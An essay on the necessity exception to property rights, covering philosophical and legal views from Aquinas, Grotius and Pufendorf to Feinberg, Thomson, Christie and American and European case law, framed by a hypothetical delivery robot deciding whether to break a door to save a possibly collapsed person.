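# May a robot break property rules to save a life? The necessity exception in ethics, law and machine reasoning

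## The question, two standard cases and the terms

Most moral traditions and legal systems let a person enter, use or damage someone else's property when a life depends on it. Philosophers and lawyers base this permission on necessity, the claim that breaking a rule was permissible, or at least excusable, because it was the only way to avert a greater harm. The rules at issue here are property rules, which give the owner of a thing the exclusive right to use, enter or dispose of it. English judges were ruling on the exception by 1609. For most of its history the rule-breaker was a human, but robots that move around other people's property could now face the same choice.

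Suppose a delivery robot reaches a small office building in the evening. Its camera picks up a shape through the glass of the locked entrance, and its software classifies the shape as a person lying on the floor. The robot sounds its horn, but the shape does not move. The robot phones the landlord, who owns the door, and its operator, the person or organisation that it acts for and that can instruct or stop it. Neither answers. An ambulance is twenty minutes away, and the robot is heavy enough to push the door in. May it do so? The shape may be a visitor whose heart has stopped and who cannot wait twenty minutes. It may also be a cleaner asleep after a shift. In that case, the robot would break the landlord's door because of a false alarm, meaning that it wrongly concludes a life is in danger.

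### Two people who saved themselves

Writers on property and life often return to two short stories. Joel Feinberg's lecture *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977) uses the first to illustrate a right that a person may justifiably act against. Feinberg thought property rights were the most plausible candidates. You are backpacking in high mountains when a blizzard you had no reason to expect puts your life in danger. You find an empty cabin, locked and boarded for the winter and plainly private. You break a window and shelter inside for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his wooden furniture to keep warm. Feinberg concludes that you were justified in doing all of this, but that you still acted against the owner's rights and so must pay for the window, the food and the furniture.

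The first half is still widely accepted. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, retells the story with a "Hiker" and an "Owner", limits the damage to the broken window, and reports widespread agreement that Hiker acts permissibly. The reasons remain in dispute. Spafford rejects the general principle behind the second half, that anyone who acts against another's right must bear at least part of the cost.

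The second story comes from *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. Before he falls into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, but Hal gets in and takes the insulin he needs to survive. In *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (2006), by the law professor George Christie, Hal first makes sure that enough remains for Carla's own daily dose. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, in which the computer scientist Bench-Capon uses the story to try out a formal model of argument, leaves out that check and instead specifies that Hal lost his insulin through no fault of his own.

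The check matters because without it Hal may be saving his life by risking Carla's, and the case is no longer one of property against life. If he makes the check, Carla loses some medicine that either of them can replace. The cabin story, at least as Feinberg tells it, does not raise this problem, since the owner is away for the winter and can wait for new furniture.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* adds a rescuer, which both stories lack. A child will die without a certain drug, and the only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch. You are out of town, and nobody can contact you in time. Thomson holds that we do nothing wrong if we break open the box and give the child the drug. She also holds that we may not kill you to save the child, because your right not to be killed is far more stringent than any right you have over a box.

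### Four questions

It is easy to run four separate questions about such cases together:

1. May the agent break the property rule?
2. Must the agent break it?
3. May the owner resist?
4. Must anyone pay the owner afterwards?

Bench-Capon asks only the first and last of these questions about Hal's case. The answers depend on each other less than the stories suggest. A person can answer yes to the first question and give almost any combination of answers to the others.

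The second question means something different for the endangered person and for a bystander. Whether the backpacker *must* save himself depends on whether he has a duty to stay alive. Feinberg sets out two readings of the right to life. On one, its holder may waive it, and on the other, the right is also a duty to go on living. For the bystander, the question is whether she must rescue him. Feinberg takes the right to life to include a claim on other people to save its holder when they can do so without danger to themselves. How far this claim extends to using a third party's property is a separate question. Someone can think that a passer-by must throw a drowning man a rope and still doubt that she must break into a boathouse to get it.

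Permission does not settle the third question either. Feinberg distinguishes a liberty from a claim-right. A person with a liberty to do something has no duty to refrain from it, but others may have an equal liberty to get in the way. A claim-right adds a duty on other people not to interfere. An owner who is at home and holds the door shut therefore wrongs the backpacker if the backpacker has a claim-right to enter, but not if he has only a liberty.

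Courts and legislators have mostly favoured the stronger reading, though sometimes on thin authority. Christie recounts *Ploof v. Putnam*, which the Supreme Court of Vermont decided in 1908. According to the complaint, a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their sloop to a private dock, the dock owner's servant cast it off, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The court allowed the claim against the owner to proceed. Section 904 of the German Civil Code bars an owner from forbidding an interference that is necessary to avert a present danger if the threatened damage is disproportionately great compared with the owner's loss. American law on movable goods is less settled than it looks. In 1934 the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, took no position on whether a person in danger may take a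 thing over its owner's objection, but in 1965 it said he may. Christie denies that private persons have any privilege to use or consume other people's goods against their wishes.

Thomson treats an owner's refusal as a separate moral problem. In a variant of the child's case, we phone the drug's owner, who refuses to let us take it. Thomson finds taking the drug suspect here in a way that it was not in the original case. But she doubts that a refusal is always decisive, and suggests that we could snap someone's ordinary toothpick to save a life even if its owner stubbornly refused. She reasons that anyone who would forbid us to take the drug must suppose that its owner places a very high value on keeping it.

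Philosophers still disagree about whether a person who uses or damages property out of necessity must pay for it, and so do courts. Feinberg thinks the backpacker owes the cabin owner for the same reason that a borrower must return what he borrowed. Thomson says we must at least offer to cover some, if not all, of your costs, though you may decline. Lawyers use the term "incomplete privilege" for a permission to cause damage that leaves a duty to pay for it. The case usually cited for it is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, decided in Minnesota in 1910. A steamship's crew kept the ship tied to a dock through a storm, replacing the ropes as they broke, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court found that the crew had acted properly but still made the shipowner pay. It remarked in passing that a starving man who takes food must pay for it once he can.

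Christie objects that nobody's life was in danger in *Vincent*, so the court did not need the remark about the starving man to decide the case. He prefers *Mouse's Case*, an English decision of 1609. A ferry was in danger of sinking on the Thames, and a passenger threw another man's goods overboard to lighten it. The judges held that when a storm causes the danger, each owner must bear the loss of his own goods for the sake of human life. Christie concludes that someone who destroys property to save a life owes nothing if neither he nor the person he saves was at fault for the danger. He and Feinberg agree that a person may break the absent owner's window, but they disagree about who must pay for it.

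The American Restatement of 1934 required payment from people who damaged property to protect their own interests, but left open whether someone acting for a third person also had to pay. The 1965 version, in its rule on movable goods, makes that rescuer liable too, but not someone who acts for the owner's benefit. In the office building, the visitor and the landlord are different people, so a human rescuer who damaged the landlord's goods to save the visitor would have to pay under the later rule.

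### Justified, excused, infringed, violated

A justification is a reason why an act was not wrong, all things considered. An excuse leaves the act wrong but spares the agent blame or punishment. Thomson's example of an excuse is a man who smashes your box in a rage. He should not have done it, but the fact that you provoked him may explain why nobody should blame him. Frantic worry might excuse the people who take the drug if the child were their own, but the child is a stranger's, and they may break the lock calmly, after weighing everything that matters. They have no ordinary excuse, yet nobody thinks they deserve blame. Thomson thinks the simplest explanation is that they did nothing wrong. She suggests that we should speak of an excuse only where the agent ought not to have acted, though she admits she has no great confidence in this test.

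The other pair of terms describes what happens to the owner's right. To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to infringe it wrongly. Feinberg borrows this distinction from Thomson to say that the backpacker in the cabin case infringes the owner's property right but does not violate it. Some philosophers, whom Spafford calls specificationists, hold that a full statement of the owner's right would contain an exception for people in mortal danger, or that the right lapses in such an emergency. On their view the backpacker has infringed nothing, so saying that he "infringed" the owner's right already assumes they are wrong.

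### The conditions most accounts share

Most accounts attach the same four conditions to the exception, even if they disagree about payment. First, there must be a present threat. Section 904 requires a present danger and article 122-7 of the French Penal Code a present or imminent one, so a walker who expects a hard winter cannot move into the cabin in October. Second, the act must be a last resort, meaning that no less harmful way of averting the threat was available. The backpacker loses his defence if he passes an open public shelter on the way to the cabin, and so does Hal if a pharmacy is open next door.

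Proportionality generally requires that the harm averted clearly exceed the harm done, but some versions are stricter than others. The German rule requires the threatened loss to be disproportionately greater than the owner's, whereas the French rule protects a person from criminal liability unless the means were out of proportion to the threat. The difference seldom matters when someone breaks a window to save a life, but it could when the danger to life is slight or doubtful and the damage is large.

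The last condition is that the agent was not at fault in creating the danger. In *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, DeGirolami reports that virtually every American jurisdiction denies the necessity defence to a person who was criminally culpable in creating the conditions that made the act necessary. Many scholars have condemned this bar, but DeGirolami defends it for people who created the danger purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Someone else's fault does not remove the agent's permission to act. The judges in *Mouse's Case* said that if the ferryman had overloaded the boat, the passengers could still lawfully throw the cargo out, but its owners could recover their loss from the ferryman.

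### How the robot's position differs

The robot outside the office building is more like Thomson's rescuers than the backpacker or Hal, because it normally acts for a third person. It has no life at stake and owns nothing it could use to pay for the door. It also follows a policy that people set before anyone knew which door the robot would face or who, if anyone, would be behind it.

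## The view that urgent need limits ownership itself

On the oldest account of the exception, the cabin's owner never had a right to keep a freezing stranger out, so the backpacker who breaks in does him no wrong. Church lawyers developed this account in the twelfth century. Van Duffel describes the dispute behind it in a review of *The Right of Necessity*, a 2016 book by the philosopher Alejandra Mancilla. Theologians at first followed Augustine's teaching that a good purpose cannot justify a sinful act, and concluded that a hungry person should starve rather than sin. The lawyers replied that human law created private property. Before that, they argued, everything was common and anyone could use what they needed, and extreme need temporarily restores that condition. By Van Duffel's account, hardly any serious scholar in Christian Europe denied the right of necessity for close to five centuries,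 though scholars disagreed about its grounds and details. Support declined in the eighteenth century.

### Aquinas and the purpose of things

Thomas Aquinas gave the view its best-known statement in the thirteenth century, in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need*. He argues that providence intends material things to meet human needs, and that no human law can cancel that purpose. Since the division of things among owners rests on human law, it cannot remove the claim that people in need have on those things. He concludes that owners owe their surplus to the poor under natural law.

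This does not yet allow the poor to take what they need. Many people are in need and the same goods cannot help them all, so Aquinas makes each owner a steward who decides whom to help. The owner loses this discretion only when the need is "manifest and urgent", for instance when someone is in imminent danger and has no other remedy. That person may take what he needs, openly or secretly, which Aquinas says is not properly theft or robbery.

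Aquinas then answers three objections. The first cites a church rule that imposed three weeks' penance on anyone who stole food, clothing or an animal out of hunger or nakedness. Aquinas says the rule concerned cases without urgent need. The second is that Aristotle counted theft among the acts whose name implies wickedness. Aquinas replies that someone who takes what he needs to live is not a thief, because it "becomes his own property by reason of that need". The third is that Augustine forbade stealing to give alms. Aquinas answers that a man may also take another's property for a neighbour in similar need. His view therefore also covers Thomson's rescuers, who break open a stranger's box to save a child.

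Aquinas also held that theft is always wrong, so his claim that such taking is not theft can look like a convenient redefinition. *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* (2023) defends him by arguing that only this claim fits a set of intuitive norms about keeping and taking. The claim also implies an answer to whether the owner may resist, because if the loaf now belongs to the starving man, an owner who snatches it back is taking someone else's bread.

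### Grotius and the first division of property

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius relied less on the purpose of things than on what the first owners must have intended. In *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), he describes an early period in which people held the earth in common and each took what he needed. As their numbers and wants grew, they divided things up by express or tacit agreement. Grotius presumes that they meant to depart as little as possible from natural equity, and so would have made an exception for extreme necessity if asked. In such cases, he argues, the original right of use revives. He denies that this right rests solely on the owner's duty of charity.

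His examples include destroying property as well as using it. If provisions run short on a voyage, everyone must share their private stock. People may pull down a neighbouring house to stop a fire, and sailors may cut the cables or nets in which their ship is caught. Breaking a door to save a life is more like these last two cases than like stealing bread, because it damages property rather than taking it.

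Grotius attaches three restrictions so that the permission does not turn into licence:

- The person in need must first try other means, such as appealing to a magistrate or asking the owner.
- He may not take from an owner who is in equal need.
- He must return the thing or its equivalent whenever he can.

To illustrate the first, Grotius cites Plato, who let a person draw water from a neighbour's well only after digging to a certain depth on his own land. Solon set the depth at forty cubits. In the office case, the calls to the landlord and the operator serve the same purpose as the digging.

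### Pufendorf and the owner's duty of humanity

Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist of the next generation, accepted the right but rejected Grotius's explanation of it. Mancilla sets out Pufendorf's three objections in an earlier article, *Samuel Pufendorf and the Right of Necessity* (2012). First, if necessity restores a world without owners, the strong may seize food from people who are just as hungry. Second, a person who takes what was already open to him has no reason to make restitution. Third, Grotius never asks whether the needy are to blame for their need, so "idle knaves" could live off the work of others.

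Grotius's text contains an answer to the first complaint. He says that even before private property existed, it was unjust to take what someone had already seized for his own use. He borrows Cicero's comparison with a theatre, where the seats are common but each spectator has a claim to the one he occupies. The other two complaints are harder to answer.

Pufendorf's own account makes two arguments. First, lawmakers aim at people's safety and know that hardly anyone can refrain from saving his own life, so we should not read their general words as covering cases of extreme need. Second, everyone has a duty of humanity to help others. This duty is normally imperfect, meaning that nobody may exact it by force, but extreme need makes it enforceable. The needy person may then complain to a magistrate or, if there is no time, seize what is at hand. Pufendorf requires that the owner has plenty and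 that the taker intends to make restitution, is not at fault for his need, and has tried everything fairer, including begging and offering to work.

On Mancilla's reading, Grotius gives the needy only a liberty to take what they need, while Pufendorf gives them a claim that the owner must respect. Van Duffel doubts this contrast because nothing in Grotius's system rules out a duty on the owner not to interfere.

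Critics have found Pufendorf's account incoherent. John Salter argues in *Grotius and Pufendorf on the Right of Necessity* (2005) that the imperfect duties of the rich cannot explain why the poor act lawfully when they take what they need. Mancilla replies that a person's right to life and limb comes before property, which people created later to prevent quarrels and encourage work. An owner who ignores someone in mortal need forfeits only the particular thing that would save that person.

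Her reply works better when the owner refuses to help than when he is away. The cabin's owner has neglected no duty, because he does not know that anyone is at his door. To explain why the backpacker may enter, Pufendorf has to rely on what the lawmakers intended, which brings him close to Grotius. But he derives that intention from the urge to save oneself, which a passer-by who breaks a door to save a stranger does not feel.

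### Hegel's comparison of the two losses

G. W. F. Hegel defends a right of necessity without relying on an account of how property began. In section 127 of his *Philosophy of Right* (1820), he treats life as the sum of a person's interests and argues that in extreme danger it has a right against another's property. Kant had denied that any such right exists. Hegel insists that the endangered person does not depend on leniency, since life can claim the right of necessity "not on the ground of equity but of right", in the translation Hrachovec quotes in his lecture slides. Hegel reasons that a man who may not save himself stands to lose his whole freedom, while the owner of a stolen loaf loses one loaf and can still own other things. He finds the same principle in the rule that lets a debtor keep the tools and clothes he needs to live.

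Hegel agrees with Aquinas only in part. Both deny that taking the loaf is ordinary theft, but Hegel says that it injures someone's property. Someone who thinks the taker infringes the owner's right, but with good reason, could accept Hegel's whole comparison.

### An exception inside the right

Modern defenders of the view usually argue from the logic of rights. Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights* (1995), reduces the cabin case to four claims that seem true but cannot all be true together:

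1. The owner has an exclusive right to the use of the cabin.
2. Everyone else therefore has a duty not to use it without her permission.
3. It is therefore impermissible for anyone else to use it without her permission.
4. The hiker may use it without her permission.

Shafer-Landau gives up the first claim. On this view, called specificationism, the owner has an absolute right that nothing can override, but the right already includes an exception for emergencies. John Oberdiek, another specificationist, argues that rights rest on more fundamental reasons, so we cannot say what a property right covers without asking what those reasons support in the circumstances.

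Specification alone does not establish that the hiker may enter. Shafer-Landau says it is a theory of how rights are structured and does not determine which exceptions they contain. A strict libertarian could use it to describe a property right with no exception for hikers. Anyone defending the exception needs a further argument about what property is for, and Aquinas and Grotius each offer one.

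#### Does such a right still guide anyone?

Nobody has listed all the exceptions to even one right. Feinberg objected that the theory therefore leaves us ignorant of which rights we have. Shafer-Landau accepts that a complete list may be impossible, since new circumstances can always force a revision. But he points out that we may know most of what a right covers without knowing all of it. We can be confident that the owner has no right to exclude the freezing hiker even if we cannot say how far the right extends in every other case.

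Thomson objects that if we must first work out whether an act is permissible and then trim the right to fit, the right cannot explain why the act was permissible. Shafer-Landau answers that the exceptions could be few and general, so we could reach a conclusion by applying the right and its exceptions to the facts. Awkward cases would sometimes require corrections, as they do for the principles of every moral theory. He adds that his rivals have the same problem, because anyone who says that a right may be overridden must also weigh the competing considerations to find out when. Soriano's *Resolving Conflicts of Rights* defends Thomson's account against Shafer-Landau.

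The reply about rivals is fair, but it shows only that specification is no worse than the alternatives. The right can guide a person at a locked door only if a short list of exceptions is nearly correct. Grotius's restrictions suggest that it might be, since someone can check in a minute or two whether there is another remedy and whether the owner seems to be in equal need. Shafer-Landau also considers that morality may be too varied for any general list. We would then have a vast number of particular rights, each belonging to one person at one time in one situation. Nobody could identify such a right before the emergency, though he says this is a difficulty for anyone who rejects general moral principles.

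### Why repay, if no right was touched?

Most people who would let the backpacker into the cabin also expect him to pay for the window. Dennis Klimchuk, in *Grotius on Property and the Right of Necessity* (2018), observes that this common pair of beliefs is surprisingly hard to justify. It is especially hard for someone who thinks the owner had no right to keep the backpacker out. Aquinas does not mention repayment in his article, and if the loaf really becomes the starving man's property, it is hard to see what he would be paying for.

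Grotius knew of writers who argued that the taker owes no compensation, because nobody owes compensation for exercising his own right. He replied that the taker never had a full right, only a permission that lasts as long as the necessity. This reply works well for things the taker still has. Grotius gives the example of the Greeks under Xenophon, who badly needed ships and seized passing vessels, but kept the cargo safe for its owners, fed the crews and paid them wages. Once the need was over, the Greeks had no ground for keeping the ships.

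Food and firewood are harder cases, because there is nothing left to return once the permission ends. To show that the backpacker owes their value, Grotius needs the further premise that the backpacker was free to use the owner's things but not at the owner's expense. The plausibility of that premise depends on how necessity affects ownership. Jean-Fabien Spitz, in *Grotius Property Right and Necessity Right*, reads Grotius as saying that pressing necessity cancels all private rights and restores the original community of goods. On that reading, the backpacker burned wood that was as much his as anyone's. Klimchuk reads the right of necessity as a constraint that natural law places on the human law of property. On this reading, the owner still owns the wood and may keep a claim to its value, even though he could not refuse its use.

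Pufendorf made the intention to repay one of his conditions. Mancilla suggests two reasons for it. People are less likely to become dependent on others if they must give back what they take, and owners are more willing to help if they expect to get their goods back. These are good reasons for lawmakers to encourage repayment, but they do not explain why the backpacker would wrong this particular owner by leaving without paying. Mancilla accepts the weaker conclusion that repayment by an innocent taker is highly commendable but that the law should not compel it.

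The philosopher Phillip Montague raised the same difficulty for specification, using Thomson's example in which you break into a stranger's freezer for a steak that will save a starving bystander. If you infringed no right, he argued, you have nothing to regret and no need to compensate the stranger or even explain yourself. Shafer-Landau replies that the stranger's interests still count morally when no right protects them. That may explain why you owe an apology, but you seem to owe the price of the steak only if the stranger has a claim against you. A specificationist could write that claim into the right, so that outsiders may use a person's property in an emergency only if they pay. This gives the expected answer, but it is open to Thomson's complaint that we are fitting the right to a verdict we had already reached.

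One could also accept that there is no debt, as Christie does for people who were not at fault for the danger. The limited-ownership view fits his position more easily than Feinberg's.

### From one emergency to chronic poverty

If a backpacker's need in a blizzard limits ownership, it is not obvious why the need of someone who is hungry every winter should not. Aquinas and Grotius give some reasons for caution. Aquinas requires the need to be manifest and urgent, and leaves the relief of ordinary poverty to the owner's judgement. Grotius's permission lasts only as long as the necessity, so for a person who is always in need it would almost never end.

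Mancilla's *The Right of Necessity* defends the extension. According to Ogunye's *Can the Right of Necessity Be Both Personal and Political?*, she argues that people without the means of subsistence may take, use or occupy what they need to survive, or the means of obtaining it, such as money or a piece of land. She sets three conditions: the need must be basic, the taker must not violate other equally important moral interests, and taking must be a last resort. The conditions do not include repayment or innocence, and Van Duffel finds it puzzling that an admirer of Pufendorf passes so quickly over his insistence on innocence. People who meet the conditions have both a liberty to take and a claim against interference by anyone, including the owner.

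Mancilla argues that a system of property binds everyone only if it leaves everyone able to subsist. People will need the right of necessity only in rare emergencies if the system meets this condition, but often if it does not. In the second case, she thinks it unreasonable to ask them to obey rules they could not rationally accept. In *Necessity Knows No Borders* she applies the same reasoning to people who migrate to subsist, and concludes that receiving countries ought not to deny them entry. The older doctrine also survives in Catholic teaching. The Second Vatican Council restated it in the 1960s, and an article in *America*, a Jesuit magazine, drew on the council's words to ask whether some of the looting in Port-au-Prince was an exercise of this right.

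The extension makes the conditions much harder to check. A blizzard is visible to everyone, and the owner of a holiday cabin is unlikely to be starving. A person who takes grain from a farmer in a poor district may not know whether the farmer can still feed his children, and the farmer may not know whether the taker was desperate. Mancilla discusses this problem and concludes that the principle should stand even if it sometimes produces unfair results. Van Duffel questions her suggestion that owners must not make the necessary resources inaccessible. He asks whether a person who lives among many burglars, some of them in real need, would have to leave his doors unlocked.

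The view also faces an old objection about public order. The English clergyman Richard Baxter wrote in 1673 that it is ordinarily a duty to die rather than take another man's goods against his will, because the theft does more harm than saving one life does good. Mancilla answers a modern form of this objection by asking why the needy should be the ones to give up their subsistence to preserve the existing order. She also predicts that their taking might push the wealthy towards reform. Ogunye accepts the first answer but finds the prediction implausible, because the peaceful occupations that did lead to lasting reform are untypical. He thinks those in power could just as well respond in ways that make reform harder. If he is right, Mancilla can still say that the hungry do no wrong by taking food, but not that their taking makes a fairer system more likely.

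In 2016, Italy's Court of Cassation ruled on a case that falls between a single emergency and chronic poverty. Roman Ostriakov, a homeless man, had paid for breadsticks in a Genoa supermarket but not for the cheese and sausages he was carrying, which were worth about four euros. The lower courts sentenced him to six months in prison and fined him 100 euros. The Court of Cassation annulled the conviction, reasoning that he had taken a small amount of food to meet an immediate and essential need for nourishment, and had therefore acted in a state of necessity, which was not a crime.

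Ostriakov's poverty was chronic, but the judges relied on his immediate hunger. Other Italian rulings have refused the defence to people who pleaded poverty in general, on the ground that public welfare can meet their needs. The case is therefore only weak evidence against Mancilla's observation that no legal system treats chronic deprivation as a justification or an excuse for using other people's property. The judges also did not have to decide that the sausages had become Ostriakov's own, as Aquinas would have. Article 2045 of the Italian Civil Code entitles a person who suffers damage from an act of necessity to an indemnity, which the judge sets at a fair amount. A person who takes what he needs may therefore owe the owner money even if he has committed no crime.

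## The view that the owner's right is justifiably infringed and a debt remains

Joel Feinberg, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Jules Coleman hold that the backpacker may break in but owes the owner money for the window, because the owner keeps his right throughout and the backpacker acted against it. They take this debt as evidence for their view, whereas people who think that need limits ownership have trouble explaining it.

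### From the debt to the right

Thomson (1976), in *Self-Defense and Rights*, argues from the example of the freezer, in which a rescuer breaks your lock to take a steak for a starving child while you are away. The argument has five steps:

1. The rescuer may break into the freezer and take the steak.
2. Afterwards she must pay for the damage and replace the steak or its price.
3. She would owe you nothing if she had done only things that you had no right to stop her doing.
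4. So she did something that you had a right that she not do.
5. Since she did not act wrongly, a person can infringe a right without violating it.

The argument is aimed at anyone who thinks that rights are absolute, meaning that every infringement of a right is also a violation. They have to say, as specificationists do, that your right already contains an exception for the dying child. Thomson regards the debt as conclusive evidence that the right contains no such exception.

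Feinberg applies the same argument to the cabin and adds that the backpacker should thank the owner and express regret for the damage. He says an owner who had no right at stake might deserve sympathy or charity, but these are different from compensation. If the owner has a right that strangers stay out, strangers have a duty to stay out, so Feinberg accepts the awkward consequence that the backpacker is justified in failing to do his duty.

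Coleman gives payment a larger role. According to Christie, Coleman treats Hal's taking of the insulin as a contract made after the event, so the taking is justified only if Hal compensates Carla. If he never pays, he violates her right. Feinberg's comparison with a debt suggests a weaker role for payment. A borrower who defaults acts wrongly, but his default does not show that he was wrong to borrow.

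Although a debt is evidence that a right was infringed, the lack of a debt is not evidence that no right was infringed. Thomson does not think that someone who kills an attacker in self-defence owes money to the attacker's heirs, or that the driver of a runaway trolley owes anything to the heirs of a man he kills by turning it away from five others. Yet she leaves open that both of them infringe a right. Someone could therefore agree with her that the backpacker infringes the owner's right and still deny that he has to pay.

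The argument also does not settle when a person may infringe a right. Thomson points out that saying the child's claim to life "overrides" your claim to the steak explains nothing if "overrides" only means that the rescuer may go ahead. Explaining the permission requires a way to measure how stringent a right is without relying on our verdicts about cases, and she does not provide one. Her examples do show that a person's right to preserve his life does not defeat every other right, since a starving man may not kill someone for food. Hardly anyone disputes the ranking when a life is certainly in danger and only a steak would be lost. The lack of a measure matters more when the danger is doubtful and the damage would be large.

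### How a veto becomes a claim for money

American courts reached a similar combination of permission and debt in two storm cases. In *Ploof v. Putnam* the dock owner argued that the family had no legal claim even if everything in their complaint was true. The Vermont courts rejected this argument, but they did not have to decide whether the family would have owed him anything if their sloop had stayed and damaged the dock.

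The court in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* gave an answer two years later. The steamship *Reynolds* had finished unloading, but the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and no tug would tow her away. The majority held her owner liable for the damage to the dock because the crew had deliberately kept her tied to it, sometimes replacing a worn rope with a larger one, and had saved the ship by means that damaged the dock. The judges added that the owner of the sloop in *Ploof* would also have had to pay for any damage to the dock there.

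Together, the two decisions limit the dock owner's control over his dock in a storm. In calm weather he can turn a boat away for any reason or name any price for letting it stay. If he kept this power in a storm, he could demand everything a drowning family owned. Instead, he has to let them tie up, and a court later decides how much he is owed for any damage.

Economists who study law describe this as a move from a "property rule" to a "liability rule". A property rule, in their narrow sense, lets others acquire a thing only at a price its owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without the owner's consent if they pay a price that someone else sets. In *Emergency Takings*, Lee credits a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed with the example of eminent domain, the government's power to take private property in return for compensation. Necessity gives a private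 person a similar power for as long as the danger lasts.

The second Restatement of Torts, published in 1965, turned the two decisions into general rules. Under section 197, a person may enter or remain on someone else's land if this is necessary, or reasonably appears necessary, to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. He must pay for the damage he does, unless he acted for the benefit of the land's possessor or the possessor's own fault caused the danger. The rule does not allow him to act for a third person if he knows or has reason to know that this person does not want his help.

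Suppose a human passer-by breaks down the door in the office case. The rule covers her if the visitor is dying, and also if she reasonably mistook a sleeping cleaner for someone dying. In both cases she owes the landlord for the door. She would owe nothing if the visitor had fallen on a stair that the landlord had carelessly left broken.

The privilege affects more than compensation for property damage. An ordinary trespasser owes a small sum for entering even if he does no harm, but a person acting from necessity does not. Cohan (2007), in *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*, describes the 1962 Massachusetts case *Rossi v. Del Duca*, in which a large dog chased a girl on her way home from school. She fled across a field behind the defendant's house, where his own dog attacked her. State law made owners pay for injuries their dogs caused, except to trespassers.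 The court held that the girl could recover because she was entitled to enter the field to escape harm. It added that a landowner has a duty to let such a person come in and stay.

The 1934 Restatement did not allow a person to break into a dwelling at all, and the 1965 version requires stronger reasons for breaking into a dwelling than into other buildings. For example, a man may break through a fence to save his drowning dog, but may not break into a house to free the same dog from a short confinement. The 1965 version also lets a person with the privilege use reasonable force against a possessor who resists. It concedes that no direct authority supports this, but argues that the privilege would be ineffective without it.

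Section 904 of the German Civil Code contains both parts of this view, since the owner may not forbid the interference but may demand compensation for his loss.

### Christie's attack

Christie thinks that lawyers and philosophers have drawn far too much from *Vincent*, a case in which only property was at stake. The crew replaced the ropes safely, and a witness said, without challenge, that the worst result of leaving the dock would have been running aground on mudflats.

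Christie also doubts that the shipowner was exercising a privilege. The crew knew that their new ropes would keep the ship pounding against the dock, so he reads this as an ordinary case of intentional damage. The two dissenting judges understood everyone to agree that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the original ropes had held, and Christie thinks this is the correct law. He imagines a guest who parks in a friend's driveway at the beach, where a storm throws the car against the house. The house may have saved the car from being swept out to sea, but Christie sees no reason why the guest should pay for the damage to the wall. The House of Lords ruled similarly in 1877, after a storm drove an abandoned ship against a dock and caused more than £2,800 of damage. It held that the shipowner was not liable without proof of negligence.

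Christie draws two conclusions from this. The first is that nobody owes a legal debt for property destroyed to save a life, unless the actor or the person saved was at fault. His main authority is *Mouse's Case*, in which a man named Mouse recovered nothing from his fellow passenger for the loss of a casket containing £113. He also relies on a 1950s case in which the crew of an oil tanker in difficulty discharged oil to stop the ship from breaking up. The oil fouled the coast, but the House of Lords held that the ship's owners did not have to pay for the cleaning. The trial judge had said that human life belongs to "a different scale of values" from property.

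Christie's practical argument is that requiring payment creates bad incentives. An airline pilot who has to make a forced landing should choose the safest ground, even if valuable flower beds cover it. If he would have to pay for the flowers, he might choose rockier ground and put his passengers in greater danger. Christie thinks the requirement is even worse when the rescuer is in no danger herself, because she would be charged for helping.

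He accepts that people who destroy property to save a life may have moral obligations to its owner, but he thinks that a choice between full payment and none is too crude. A poor man should perhaps not have to spend the last of his money replacing a rich man's window, and a wealthy owner might find an offer of money insulting. Depending on the case, the person who destroyed the property may owe only thanks, or more than it was worth. That person may also owe the same forbearance to others who later need to destroy his own property.

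The other conclusion is that private people have no legal privilege to use up someone else's goods against the owner's wishes. Suppose Carla comes home while Hal is reaching for the insulin. She might doubt his estimate of how much she needs, or worry about replacing what he takes. Christie holds that she may refuse and stand in his way, and may defend herself if he pushes her. She may not use deadly force unless she reasonably believes he will take all the insulin. If Hal gets the insulin anyway, he has taken it wrongfully and owes her its value. A prosecutor could charge him with assault and theft.

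Christie describes what the Restatement's rule on movable goods would permit. An injured man may take a bystander's scarf for a tourniquet even if the bystander objects, and a patient may take medicine from a pharmacist who refuses to sell it. In the 1934 version, an injured man could even require an unwilling driver to take him to hospital, which Christie says amounts to permission to kidnap. The drafters dropped that example in 1965.

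He also thinks we sympathize with the people in the cabin and insulin cases partly because such emergencies are rare. Cities contain many hungry and homeless people, and he does not believe society could tolerate their taking what they need. In his view, owners have a moral duty to help, but the needy may not enforce it. He finds the same attitude in folk tales, where people who refuse to share suffer bad luck rather than robbery.

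### Do the authorities support him?

Cohan states the law differently. He says a person who acts from private necessity must ordinarily pay for the damage, and he counts using or consuming goods over their owner's objection as part of the doctrine. For the backpacker's debt, however, he relies on intuition and the Restatement. The first two cases he discusses, *Rossi* and *Depue v. Flatau*, do not concern such a debt. In both, the person in danger was suing the property owner. In *Depue*, a farmer's dinner guest fell ill, and the farmer refused to let him stay and sent him into a winter night in which he nearly froze.

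Cohan therefore confirms that lawyers commonly state the rule Christie rejects, but does not show that decided cases give it much support. The 1965 Restatement's drafters admitted that there was "scarcely any authority" for their rule on movable goods. According to Christie, neither version of the Restatement cites a case in which a court awarded compensation for property destroyed to save a life.

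But his authorities are weaker than he suggests. If the barge in *Mouse's Case* had sunk, the casket would have sunk with it, so the passenger who threw the casket overboard may have caused Mouse no loss. The cabin's window, by contrast, was in no danger until the backpacker arrived. Christie explains that under maritime law, the owners of the ship and of all its cargo now share the cost of goods thrown overboard in an emergency, though the people whose lives are saved pay nothing. Mouse would recover much of his loss today if that law applied to the barge. In the tanker case, the ship and its cargo were in danger as well as the crew, and the House of Lords relied on a finding that the ship's owners had not been negligent.

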